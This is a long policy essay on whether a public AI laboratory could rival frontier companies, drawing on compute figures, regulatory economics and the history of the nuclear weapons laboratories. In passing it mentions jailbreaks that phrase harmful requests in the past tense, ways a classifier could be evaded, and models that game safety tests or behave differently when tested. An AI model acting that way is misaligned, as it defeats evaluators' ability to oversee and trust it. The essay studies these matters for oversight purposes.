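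In the United States the public share is smaller still. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, reports that the country houses 74.4 per cent of the world's compute and that the private sector owns almost 94 per cent of that, which leaves public bodies with little more than 6 per cent. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

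The developers of the best models do not necessarily own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures each developer's compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, all with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. So compute is unlike plutonium, which no private party could lawfully own. These two companies built leading models on rented chips, and a government with enough money could do the same.

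But it would have to bid against them. The leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

The government's own machines are much smaller. Lux, the first major computer that the Department of Energy has added for the Genesis Mission, has just over 4,000 AMD chips. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs it, Lux can perform 20 quintillion operations a second (20 exaflops) when training AI models. That is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using about 170 times that much computing power nearly a year before Lux entered the Top500 list of supercomputers at 14th place in November 2026. The Genesis Mission gets only half of Lux's time. The rest is for paying partners and for AMD, which shared the cost.

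Larger machines are planned. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, the Department of Energy promised two for Argonne National Laboratory: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Solstice would have equaled about 230,000 H100s, slightly more than the largest company site had in February 2025. According to daily.dev's summary of NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, Nvidia now plans to use its newer Vera Rubin chips. That would raise the figure considerably. But in mid-2026 the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* still described both machines as in the early stages of development. Los Alamos is to get two more Vera Rubin machines, Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

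By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single company site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues and a public machine takes two years to build, the record will be about ten times higher when the machine is finished than when officials announced it.

*Genesis Mission*, a set of slides on the programme (Myshatyn, 2026), puts the Department of Energy's supercomputers at about 230 megawatts in total, which probably includes machines not yet built. In November 2026 the largest single company site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts.

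Spending explains most of this gap. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $413 billion of capital investments in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. By October, the four companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers commitments by more than 15 federal agencies, and not all of that money is new. Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist who criticised the case for public AI, notes that the mission launched without additional funding and that a $293 million call for research in March 2026 was not new investment either. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, about ten times the Genesis figure.

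These sums are not strictly comparable, because the federal commitments do not cover a single time period and companies spend much of their money on serving customers. OpenAI used about half its compute that way in 2025. But the gap is too large for such adjustments to close. Compute is the only part of frontier expertise that money alone could buy, but it would take far more money than any public AI programme has had.

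### Weights

A model's weights are a computer file, and companies guard it because anyone who gets hold of it can copy it. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes unreleased weights as high-value targets for foreign spies and cites FBI warnings that China and other states are going after American AI firms.

Companies normally sell the use of a model without handing over its weights, although OpenAI has installed models on a computer at Los Alamos. A government could presumably get more copies through negotiation or legislation, but they might not stay useful for long. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier company to imagine the government forcing a developer to hand over a model. In this scenario the model is a "depreciating asset". Other companies have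 something better within three months, and within a year the model may be worse than what a skilled hobbyist can run at home.

The scenario is invented, but its timing is plausible given how quickly downloadable models have been catching up. A state that obtained one set of weights would know a great deal about one model, but that knowledge would soon be out of date. To stay informed, it would need a steady supply of new weights or the ability to make its own models.

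### Data, records of use and written methods

Anyone can collect training data from text on the public internet, and those with money can also license archives or pay specialists to write new examples. According to CSIS, companies are reaching the limits of what they can scrape from the web or generate artificially, which makes any other source more valuable.

The best of these other sources is probably the companies' own customers. People who use a product show the developer which answers they prefer, where the model fails and what they do next, and jhallard says companies feed this back into training. OpenAI serves around a billion people. Its records are technically easy to copy, but privacy promises and commercial interest prevent the company from selling them. A public laboratory could not produce its own records without a product that people wanted to use.

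These records also matter for safety. An evaluator can test whether a model could help a hacker, but only the company that runs the model can see how many hackers are trying to use it. Egan and colleagues cite several cases in which the public learned of misuse because a company chose to report it. In February 2024 OpenAI disclosed that it had disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using its models to refine malicious software. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a user with limited technical skill had developed software that usually takes more expertise to write.

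Written methods include training code, records of experiments, and rules for mixing data. They are as easy to copy as weights but of limited use to an outsider, because a refinement designed for one company's models may not work on another's. jhallard contrasts such refinements with new chips, which any competitor knows how to install.

Companies also disclose little about these methods. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Disclosure was poorest on training data, training compute and what happens after release. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and companies added to the index that year, so it doesn't show that every developer became more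 secretive. Even so, the average is low for an industry that makes nearly all the notable models.

A company may promise to disclose information about its AI systems and still be slow to do so. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly what its systems could do. According to Egan and colleagues, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, published a brief summary three weeks later and took more than a month to provide a fuller safety evaluation.

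### Tacit knowledge of large training runs

A public laboratory that wanted to build frontier models would find it harder to get people than chips. jhallard writes that there is no settled recipe. Staff choose settings for an expensive training run partly by instinct, an experiment may work very well for reasons nobody understands, and a disappointing run may take a long investigation to explain. This experience stays with the people who had it, and much of it depends on colleagues who know each other's work.

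jhallard's main evidence is Meta, which hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, and still failed to rejoin the top American developers. Events since then partly support this. Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 44 on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. (Meta has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which that comparison leaves out.) Meta had money, chips, data and famous researchers, so something else must have been missing.

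I would not put too much weight on a single company, which could have failed through bad management or bad luck.

Tacit knowledge also moves between companies more easily than jhallard's account of Meta suggests. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and senior staff from OpenAI founded Anthropic. A bomb designer who left Los Alamos had no plutonium to work with, but an AI researcher who resigns can use the same skills wherever there is enough compute.

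So a government can't seize this knowledge, but it can hire the people who have it. Pay is only part of the difficulty, because by jhallard's account many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the mission and working on interesting problems. A public laboratory might attract some of them for those reasons, but it would need enough of them to form a working team and enough compute to keep them interested.

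### Models that companies have not released

Outsiders know least about the models that a company is still training or testing. The company's own staff can use such a model before anyone else can buy it, and competitors cannot copy it without stealing it. It also has no market price. A public body that wants to examine an unreleased model needs the developer's consent or a law that compels access.

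The timing of access matters most for judging safety, because an official who can test a model only after its release learns of a dangerous ability at the same time as everyone else. It matters less for general research on how models behave, which can usually wait a few months.

### What anyone can download

The evidence against a private monopoly is strong. Besides the published research and free software, it includes models whose weights a public laboratory can download without permission, and which are close behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, uses benchmark scores to estimate that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity,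 where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Both estimates exclude unreleased closed models, so the gap to the true frontier is larger.

A laboratory that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, study the calculations inside it, and train it further. It can remove the safeguards to find out what the model would do without them. It can also repeat a test as often as it likes, and the developer can't withdraw access or see what the testers are looking for. This is better for developing evaluation methods than the access most companies sell to their best models.

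But weights reveal little about how a model was made. The file contains only the final numbers from training, not the documents that the developer used or threw out, the failed runs, or the behaviour that the developer rewarded. A laboratory could discover that a model gives dangerous advice on viruses without being able to tell which data caused this, or whether the developer had trained the model to do well on a particular safety test. The laboratory also could not learn from the weights how to build a better model.

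An American laboratory that relies on the strongest downloadable models also depends, awkwardly, on Chinese companies continuing to give them away. The Department of Energy has begun to take an interest in the alternative, and its page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists an open models initiative that opened for applications in August 2026.

This narrows the second premise a good deal. Only the companies have a lead of some months, experience making the newest models, and records of how people use them. A public laboratory could learn most of the rest.

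### What the state alone holds

The state has secrets of its own that bear on AI, including nuclear weapons designs and test results. American companies cannot lawfully see most of this material without clearance. Intelligence agencies also know things about foreign weapons programmes and hackers that no company could learn from its own customers. Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands", but also argue that the companies lack the expertise to judge threats to national security, and that only the government can supply it in fields such as nuclear weapons.

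The laboratories can also produce knowledge that nobody else can. According to CSIS, machines such as El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore simulate nuclear reactions, weapons effects and the decay of materials at an unmatched scale, and the laboratories have decades of archived data, much of it never organized. Under the White House's plans for the Genesis Mission, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear weapons, would train AI to trace nuclear material and bomb debris to their source. Other agencies would contribute veterans' health records and genomes, and more than 150 petabytes of data from space missions.

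The government can trade its data with companies, which are short of good data. The data is less useful to a public laboratory that judges AI, because nearly all of it concerns weapons, diseases, materials or enemies, and very little concerns how a model works. An NNSA scientist can recognise a dangerous answer about bomb design at once, but has no special advantage in working out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

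### The nuclear-content classifier

Anthropic and the NNSA have worked together on nuclear safeguards for AI, which neither could have developed well alone. They began in early 2024 by assessing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They then built a classifier, an AI system designed to tell worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors, medicine or policy. Anthropic described the result in August 2025 in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

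The company knew how to build a classifier and could run it on real conversations, but it did not know which questions a serious bomb-maker would ask. The people who did know could not simply tell it, because much of the answer was secret. The NNSA's experts could recognise a dangerous line of questioning, but they did not run a chatbot and could not see what people were asking Claude.

The solution was for each side to share less than it knew. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could give Anthropic's technical staff without revealing the secrets behind them. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, so it did not have to show the government its customers' messages. In preliminary testing, the classifier sorted 96 per cent of conversations correctly, and Anthropic deployed it on Claude.

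That figure is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about everyday use than it seems. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than real cases, and a determined person might phrase questions in ways that the artificial conversations did not include. Anthropic said early results on real traffic were good, but the NNSA could not have fully checked this without seeing the traffic.

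The case is still good evidence that a state can work with private expertise it does not own. The government contributed its weapons scientists' knowledge, which Anthropic needed and could not buy from anyone else. That bargaining position is unusual, because AI companies have their own cybersecurity experts and probably know more than any government about how to train a model to be honest.

### Whether a public laboratory could rent expertise from AI

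AI may reduce the need for scarce experts. Models can now write software and carry out a growing share of research, so a laboratory that can't recruit enough engineers might pay for AI agents instead. jhallard points out that every frontier company is trying to automate as much of its research as possible, and that success would make it less dependent on a few irreplaceable people. If some of their skill ends up in models that anyone can rent, a public laboratory could get expertise it could never have hired.

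The companies, however, get the same help sooner and get more of it. Their researchers can use a new model before its release, and they use it heavily. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices an outside customer would pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A public laboratory would have to pay those prices, whereas OpenAI only has to pay to run the computers. Better coding models also help a company build the next model faster, and jhallard considers this the most important of the advantages that keep leading companies ahead.

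A supplier can also cut off a customer. Staff at xAI reportedly used Claude to write software until Anthropic stopped them. A public laboratory would be in an odder position, because it might be renting a company's model to help judge that company's next one. If the rented model had a subtle fault, the laboratory's tools could have the same fault.

Downloadable models would avoid some of these problems, since nobody can withdraw them and a laboratory could use one developer's model to check another's. But they would be several months behind the companies' own, and as AI speeds up the work, the companies get further ahead in the same number of months. Rented expertise will probably leave a public laboratory further behind in building frontier models. The prospects are better for evaluating those models, because a few skilled people with many competent agents could run far more tests than they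 could by hand, provided that someone lets them test the right model.

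## How reversed information asymmetry weakens a public laboratory

A public laboratory would know less than the companies about frontier AI. How much this harms its work for the state depends on what the companies can do with their advantage. Governments regularly deal with people who know more than they do, including taxpayers and builders who bid for bridges. The laboratory's disadvantage therefore does not by itself mean that it would serve the state less well than the nuclear laboratories did, which is an assumption of the argument about ownership.

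Economists distinguish hidden information, which one party has at the outset and the other cannot see, from hidden action, which one party takes later and the other cannot observe. A developer has hidden information if it knows its new model can write dangerous malware, and it takes hidden action if it promises three months of safety testing but quietly stops after three weeks.

### What an informed company can gain

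Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, considered a regulator who has to set a monopoly's prices and subsidies without knowing its costs. The regulator can ask the firm what its costs are, but the firm may gain by exaggerating. Their solution makes the terms depend on the costs the firm reports, so that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by lying.

Getting a company to be honest about its costs is expensive. Suppose a job would cost a company either $60 million or $100 million, and only the company knows which. A regulator who must have the job done has to offer $100 million, so a company with low costs keeps $40 million because of what it knows. Economists call this an information rent.

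Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added hidden action in 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the scientific background to Tirole's Nobel prize in economics, sets out their model. The firm's final cost C equals β − e, where β is what the job would cost without special effort and e is the saving from the manager's effort. The regulator sees C but not β or e, so it can't tell whether a low cost reflects a low β or hard work. A fixed price gives the manager a full incentive to cut costs but leaves an efficient firm with a large rent. Reimbursing whatever the firm spends removes both the rent and the incentive.

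Laffont and Tirole found that the best policy is a menu of contracts. The most efficient firm chooses a fixed-price contract, and the others choose contracts under which the state pays part of any overrun. The regulator accepts some waste because eliminating it would mean paying larger rents.

An AI developer's rent might be extra time rather than money. If officials learn of a flaw in a model, for example, the developer could tell them that a one-week repair will take six months. Officials who don't want to shut down a useful product will probably agree to the delay, and the developer can keep selling the flawed model for nearly all of that time.

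A public laboratory could improve on this without knowing as much as the developer. If its engineers had repaired similar flaws in downloadable models and never needed more than two months, officials could set the deadline at two months. The Academy notes that anything that reduces the regulator's uncertainty helps, including comparison with similar firms. Since several companies make frontier models, a laboratory that tested all of them could ask why one company needs six months for a repair that a rival made in one month. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers make comparisons too, pointing to competitors with weaker internal governance to justify leaving their own as it is.

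AI is in one respect harder to regulate than the textbook case, because Laffont and Tirole's regulator at least sees the final cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that harm from an AI system can be diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Officials may therefore never find out whether a developer's safety work was any good, in which case they can't reward or punish the developer for it.

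Repeated dealings also create a ratchet effect. A developer that repairs a flaw in a week this year can expect a one-week deadline next year, so it has a reason to take its time. Laffont and Tirole proved in 1988 that if a regulator can't make commitments beyond the current contract, no first contract will get every type of firm to reveal itself. Regulators who want honest answers may have to limit how they use them, for example by promising to review a price cap only every few years. Because the proposed National AI Laboratory would have no power to punish anyone, it could make such a promise more believably than a regulator, but it would also have little leverage over a company that preferred to say nothing.

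### Why silence does not give a developer away

In theory, sellers should not be able to hide low quality for long by staying silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will end up disclosing it, because buyers will think the worst of anyone who doesn't. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reduces the argument to a simple game. Quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and a seller can either prove its number or stay silent. If buyers assume that silent sellers average 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers average 2, so those with a 3 disclose too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 also disclose. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by disclosing, so buyers can safely assume that a silent seller has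 a 1.

If AI developers behaved like this, a public laboratory would hardly need a right of access. It could ask to see the evidence and take a refusal to mean that the evidence was unfavorable. But the result holds only if sellers know their own quality and can prove it cheaply, and if buyers know this and infer poor quality from silence. All of these conditions are harder to meet in AI.

A developer can't prove that a model is safe the way a food company can prove how many calories are in a salad dressing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people use general-purpose models in too many ways for any test to anticipate every failure, and researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Published results are also hard for outsiders to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information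 rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies can also choose which benchmark scores to publish, a problem that *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) raises in a study of buyers who can't see how good an AI system is.

Honest companies also have reasons to withhold information. A developer that describes its training methods helps its rivals, and one that describes its monitoring system in detail may show attackers how to get around it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies to resist disclosing advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and to hesitate to report harmful incidents because doing so could hurt their reputations. Because careful and careless developers both have reasons to stay silent, officials can't infer much from a company's silence.

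Sometimes the developer does not know the answer either, and may prefer not to know. Jin and colleagues cite an older theory in which sellers avoid testing their products so that nobody can later demand the results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that pressure to publish may similarly discourage AI developers from looking too closely at their own practices. Officials may also not know that there is anything to ask about, because a company's silence about a model raises no suspicion if nobody outside has heard of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently determine which systems a company is using internally or what those systems can do.

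Even when all the other conditions hold, people are bad at interpreting silence. Jin and colleagues had volunteers play their game for 45 rounds, with roles assigned at random each time. Senders saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. They earned more when the receiver guessed high, while receivers earned more for guessing accurately. Senders stayed silent more often than the theory predicts, and this earned them more because many receivers guessed far above the true average of the hidden numbers. Receivers did better when the experimenters told them how often senders with each number had disclosed it, and also when they learned the true number after every round.

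Officials who oversee AI rarely get feedback like that. A laboratory could publish disclosure rates for good and bad models only if it had already tested the models of companies that disclosed nothing. Its suspicions alone would also do a developer little harm. In Milgrom's version of the theory, a doubtful customer buys less, whereas a laboratory has to persuade a purchaser or regulator to act.

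The theory still describes part of what happens. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* cites research on food labels in which makers of healthier products disclosed voluntarily and others often did not. Compulsory labels then exposed the difference and shifted demand. The same research tradition finds that outside verification partly disciplines markets where quality is hard to see. These findings are a reason to work out how much an official gains from an independent test and how much of that gain a developer can take away.

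### A worked example

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and developers know which ones are. Developers of safe models always report "safe". Developers of dangerous models report "safe" half the time and admit the danger otherwise. Out of 1,000 models, an official will receive 900 "safe" reports from developers of safe models and 50 from developers of dangerous ones. The chance that a model with a "safe" report is dangerous is therefore 50 in 950, or about 5.3 per cent. Even an unreliable report helps the official, who would otherwise put the chance at 10 per cent.

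Suppose a public laboratory now tests the models. Its test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models, including the same share of those whose developers lied, and never raises a false alarm. It therefore exposes 30 of the 50 and misses 20. If a developer reports "safe" and the laboratory finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 20 in 920, or about 2.2 per cent.

Finally, suppose developers limit what the laboratory can see, so the same test catches only 20 per cent of dangerous models. It now misses 40 of the 50, and the chance of danger stays at 40 in 940, or about 4.3 per cent.

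| What the official has | Dangerous models remaining | Safe models remaining | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A "safe" report | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |
| A "safe" report and a clean result, full access | 20 | 900 | 2.2% |
| A "safe" report and a clean result, limited access | 40 | 900 | 4.3% |

In general, suppose p is the share of models that are dangerous, q is the share of dangerous models whose developers report them as "safe", and c is the share of those misreported models that the test catches. The chance that a model is dangerous despite a "safe" report and a passed test is then pq(1 − c) ÷ [pq(1 − c) + (1 − p)]. A developer that can't change p can still control q through what it reports and lower c by restricting access.

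Hiring more people would not necessarily make up for limited access. Suppose the limits make two-thirds of the dangerous models look harmless in any test the laboratory could run. That would explain the fall from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, since the staff would be catching 60 per cent of the third they could still detect. A much larger laboratory with perfect staff would catch all of that third but none of the rest, leaving the chance of danger at about 3.6 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the smaller, more fallible laboratory with full access. Access can matter as much as size, but officials with money to spend on a laboratory may find it much easier to increase its size.

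A developer's refusal to give full access can be evidence that its model is dangerous. If every developer of a dangerous model limits access but only half the developers of safe ones do, then 40 of the 490 models that pass a limited test are dangerous, or about 8.2 per cent. An official should therefore be more worried after that clean result than after the "safe" report alone. The behaviour of volunteers in the disclosure experiment suggests that many officials would instead be relieved that the laboratory had found nothing.

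Real officials are worse off than the one in the example, because nobody can tell them what share of dangerous models a test catches. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Companies that allowed more access usually did so under confidential contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work.

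An evaluator also needs more than access to the model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and those who demand evidence from them, mostly in lawsuits. Disputes tend to focus on the model and, increasingly, the data, with little attention to expertise, computing power and the software tools that companies build for their own analyses. A laboratory that received a model's weights but lacked the computers to test it thoroughly would still be in the bottom row of the table.

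### Capture, secrecy and a shortage of staff

Several other problems leave officials just as badly informed. To tell them apart, imagine that the companies handed over everything they know tomorrow.

Disclosure by AI companies would not be enough if a public laboratory lacked staff with the skills to judge their models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a warning of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly distinguishes corporate secrecy, which disclosure can in principle remove, from a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what overseers can understand. It uses the sociologists Collins and Evans's term "interactional expertise" for the ability to hold a competent conversation with specialists without being able to do their work. AI regulators mostly rely on this kind of expertise, which becomes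 less adequate as the systems become more capable.

If the laboratory understood the models but kept quiet to please the companies, the problem would be regulatory capture. Laffont and Tirole modelled this in 1991 with a government, an agency and a firm. The agency sometimes learns that the firm's costs are low, and the firm offers it a favour, such as a lucrative job, to conceal this. The firm will pay up to the value of the rent it is protecting, so the more a company gains from officials' ignorance, the more it can afford to spend on preserving it. Relying on company experts also risks bias even without a bribe. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that firms' expertise is entangled with their self-interest.

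Even if the laboratory reported honestly to its sponsor, the government might keep the report secret. The public would then know no more than before, although the laboratory had closed the information gap between the company and the state. CSET thinks the government may sometimes want to keep frontier capabilities ambiguous while preparing a response, but also sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information.

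The developer itself may not know whether its model is safe. In that case nobody is hiding anything, and both sides need better science.

Higher pay addresses a public laboratory's staff shortage, and conflict-of-interest rules help with capture, but neither gives the laboratory information that a company has chosen to withhold.

### What officials did not know about their own laboratories

The nuclear laboratories' scientists had the expertise, and presidents, members of Congress and arms negotiators depended on what those scientists told them. Yet the laboratories are supposed to be the case in which the state was well informed. If the state benefited from the laboratories despite this dependence, it is fair to ask why depending on AI companies should be any worse.

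In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore was developing an X-ray laser, a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to power beams that could destroy missiles. Edward Teller, the laboratory's most famous physicist, wrote to the president's science adviser in December 1983 that the programme was ready for engineering. A year later Teller told Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about a design that had not undergone a nuclear test. He said a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

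Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, thought these letters too optimistic and drafted corrections. In one, he called a weapon like the one Teller had described "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send them, and Woodruff did not. He later resigned from the post and filed a grievance. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that promising accounts of the laser had helped Livermore win more federal money.

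GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) found that Woodruff and other laboratory managers had made many statements similar to Teller's. Woodruff was also able to raise his objections in person with the science adviser and Nitze, though not with the national security adviser or the director of the CIA, who had heard similar claims. Livermore scientists who knew the programme disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. Despite these complications, it is hard to see how an arms negotiator could have judged the statements without help from the laboratory making them.

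The laboratories had interests in policy as well as money. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, told Los Alamos Science, the laboratory's magazine, that he and Batzel met President Carter for almost two hours and "influenced Carter with facts", so that Carter did not introduce a complete ban on nuclear tests. Agnew may have exaggerated his own influence, and Carter had other advisers. Even so, the heads of two laboratories that carried out nuclear tests were advising a president on whether to ban those tests, and he could not easily check their facts.

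Congress later found a way to check the laboratory's advice, by getting a second opinion from inside it. In March 1987 six members of Congress asked Batzel to let Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, study whether the United States needed nuclear tests to keep its existing weapons reliable. Batzel agreed to give Kidder the materials, and had the laboratory's managers write their own report. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, concluded that tests were necessary, because a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Kidder reviewed the same history in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* and concluded that the existing weapons deserved a high degree of confidence, and that remanufactured ones could be trusted without nuclear tests.

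State ownership of nuclear knowledge gave officials ways to find things out, though it did not keep them well informed. GAO's auditors interviewed Livermore's scientists, compared their letters and briefings, and gave a classified account to the congressman who had requested the review. Congress could pick a dissenter by name. The laboratory did not have to worry that its answers would reach a commercial rival, and it could not easily refuse to give them, because the government owned the secrets and funded its work.

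An AI company asked the same questions can reply that the answers are trade secrets. Its owners may lose money if the answers are bad, and its competitors may gain customers while it delays a release to run more tests. Its employees are also more exposed than Woodruff was. CSET cites an open letter in which current and former staff of frontier AI companies called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient, because those protections focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worry the staff are not yet regulated.

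Livermore wanted funding as surely as any company wants profit, so self-interest is not new. Private ownership mainly adds a legitimate ground for refusal. Competition can even help the state, because rivals have the skill to find each other's faults and some reason to look for them. The government set up Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed the safety of each other's systems.

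Nuclear officials had to rely on a laboratory that knew the facts, but officials with a public AI laboratory would have to rely on one that got its information from companies, so a mistake or a half-truth could enter at either step. The laboratory would help only if it reduced officials' ignorance about the companies by more than its own errors and interests added to it. That seems achievable if the laboratory can inspect the models. If it can't, officials might do better to question the companies directly, since they would at least know who was making the claims.

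### The four services without ownership

Public ownership mattered in the nuclear case largely because it came with a right to inspect and with staff who did the work themselves. These two advantages matter more for some of the laboratory's services than for others.

Reversed information asymmetry most weakens a public laboratory's ability to build AI models, because the laboratory would have to keep acquiring both the companies' experience and their computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and finds that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

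The laboratory could still build things that require scarce resources the state holds, such as tests that draw on classified weapons data. It should probably also build some small models of its own. People who have never trained a model have only conversational expertise, so a developer could more easily mislead them.

Judging depends much less on ownership. Financial auditors routinely judge the accounts of companies they don't own, and Brundage and colleagues use financial auditing as one of their main precedents for AI. They propose four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor has to take on the company's word. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and they count a review by METR, an evaluation group, of an Anthropic risk report among the first to reach it. At the highest level an auditor could rule out any deception that mattered, but nobody yet knows how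 to do that, so even a fully cooperative company could not now give a public laboratory certainty.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private firms under public supervision, because governments struggle to keep enough specialists and to adapt as fast as the industry. Private auditors could pay specialists better, but they would need the same access, and if developers paid them they would have a reason to be lenient, as Enron's auditors did. Audits also have to be repeated, because companies keep changing their systems and an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A laboratory therefore needs continuing access that the developer can't withdraw when the results are embarrassing. Voluntary arrangements are weak on this point, and Egan and colleagues expect them to become less adequate as transparency costs companies more.

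Ownership of AI models matters more for some questions than others. If a minister or a president asks how soon AI will be able to carry out some kind of attack, the best evidence may be a company's unannounced model that the laboratory has never seen. But the state's own engineers and intelligence agencies probably know more than the company about what the attack would do to a power grid, or which foreign government is preparing one. The X-ray laser also shows that the best-informed adviser can be the one with the strongest interest in promoting a project. A public AI laboratory with no model to promote would know less about AI than Livermore knew about bombs, but might give more disinterested advice.

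Preserving knowledge would change the most in character. Miller and colleagues told Congress that no weapon specification had ever been complete. Two recent warheads had exploded with less force than experienced designers predicted, and Livermore could not explain why. Miller and colleagues also warned that without nuclear tests, designers' judgement could fade within three to five years, as it had during the 1958 to 1961 testing pause. They were arguing for more tests, so they had a motive to stress how fragile the skill was, but other evidence on tacit knowledge also suggests that such skill is fragile.

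Nuclear weapons stay in service for decades, so preserving old skills is worth the expense. Know-how about AI models goes out of date much faster, and the laboratory would have little of it to preserve anyway. It could instead keep a record of what each developer claimed about its models, what the tests found and what happened after release. After ten years of testing models from every major developer, its staff would know which kinds of assurance had usually proved reliable. No single company could know that about its rivals, and the state would own the record outright, as long as its agreements with the companies allowed the laboratory to keep the results.

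## What access governments have obtained to company knowledge so far

By December 2026, no government had secured pre-release access to frontier models without the developer being able to withdraw it. The United States and Britain test frontier models by agreement with their developers. In August, the European Commission gained a legal right to examine models, and the US Department of Energy has become a large user of them. Governments have learned very different amounts from these arrangements, and company secrecy explains only part of the difference.

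### CAISSI and its partners

What is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) depends on voluntary agreements with companies. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

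At first the centre published results anyway. In late 2024 it and UK AISI released joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, having tested both models before release. According to UK AISI, the two bodies found in July 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

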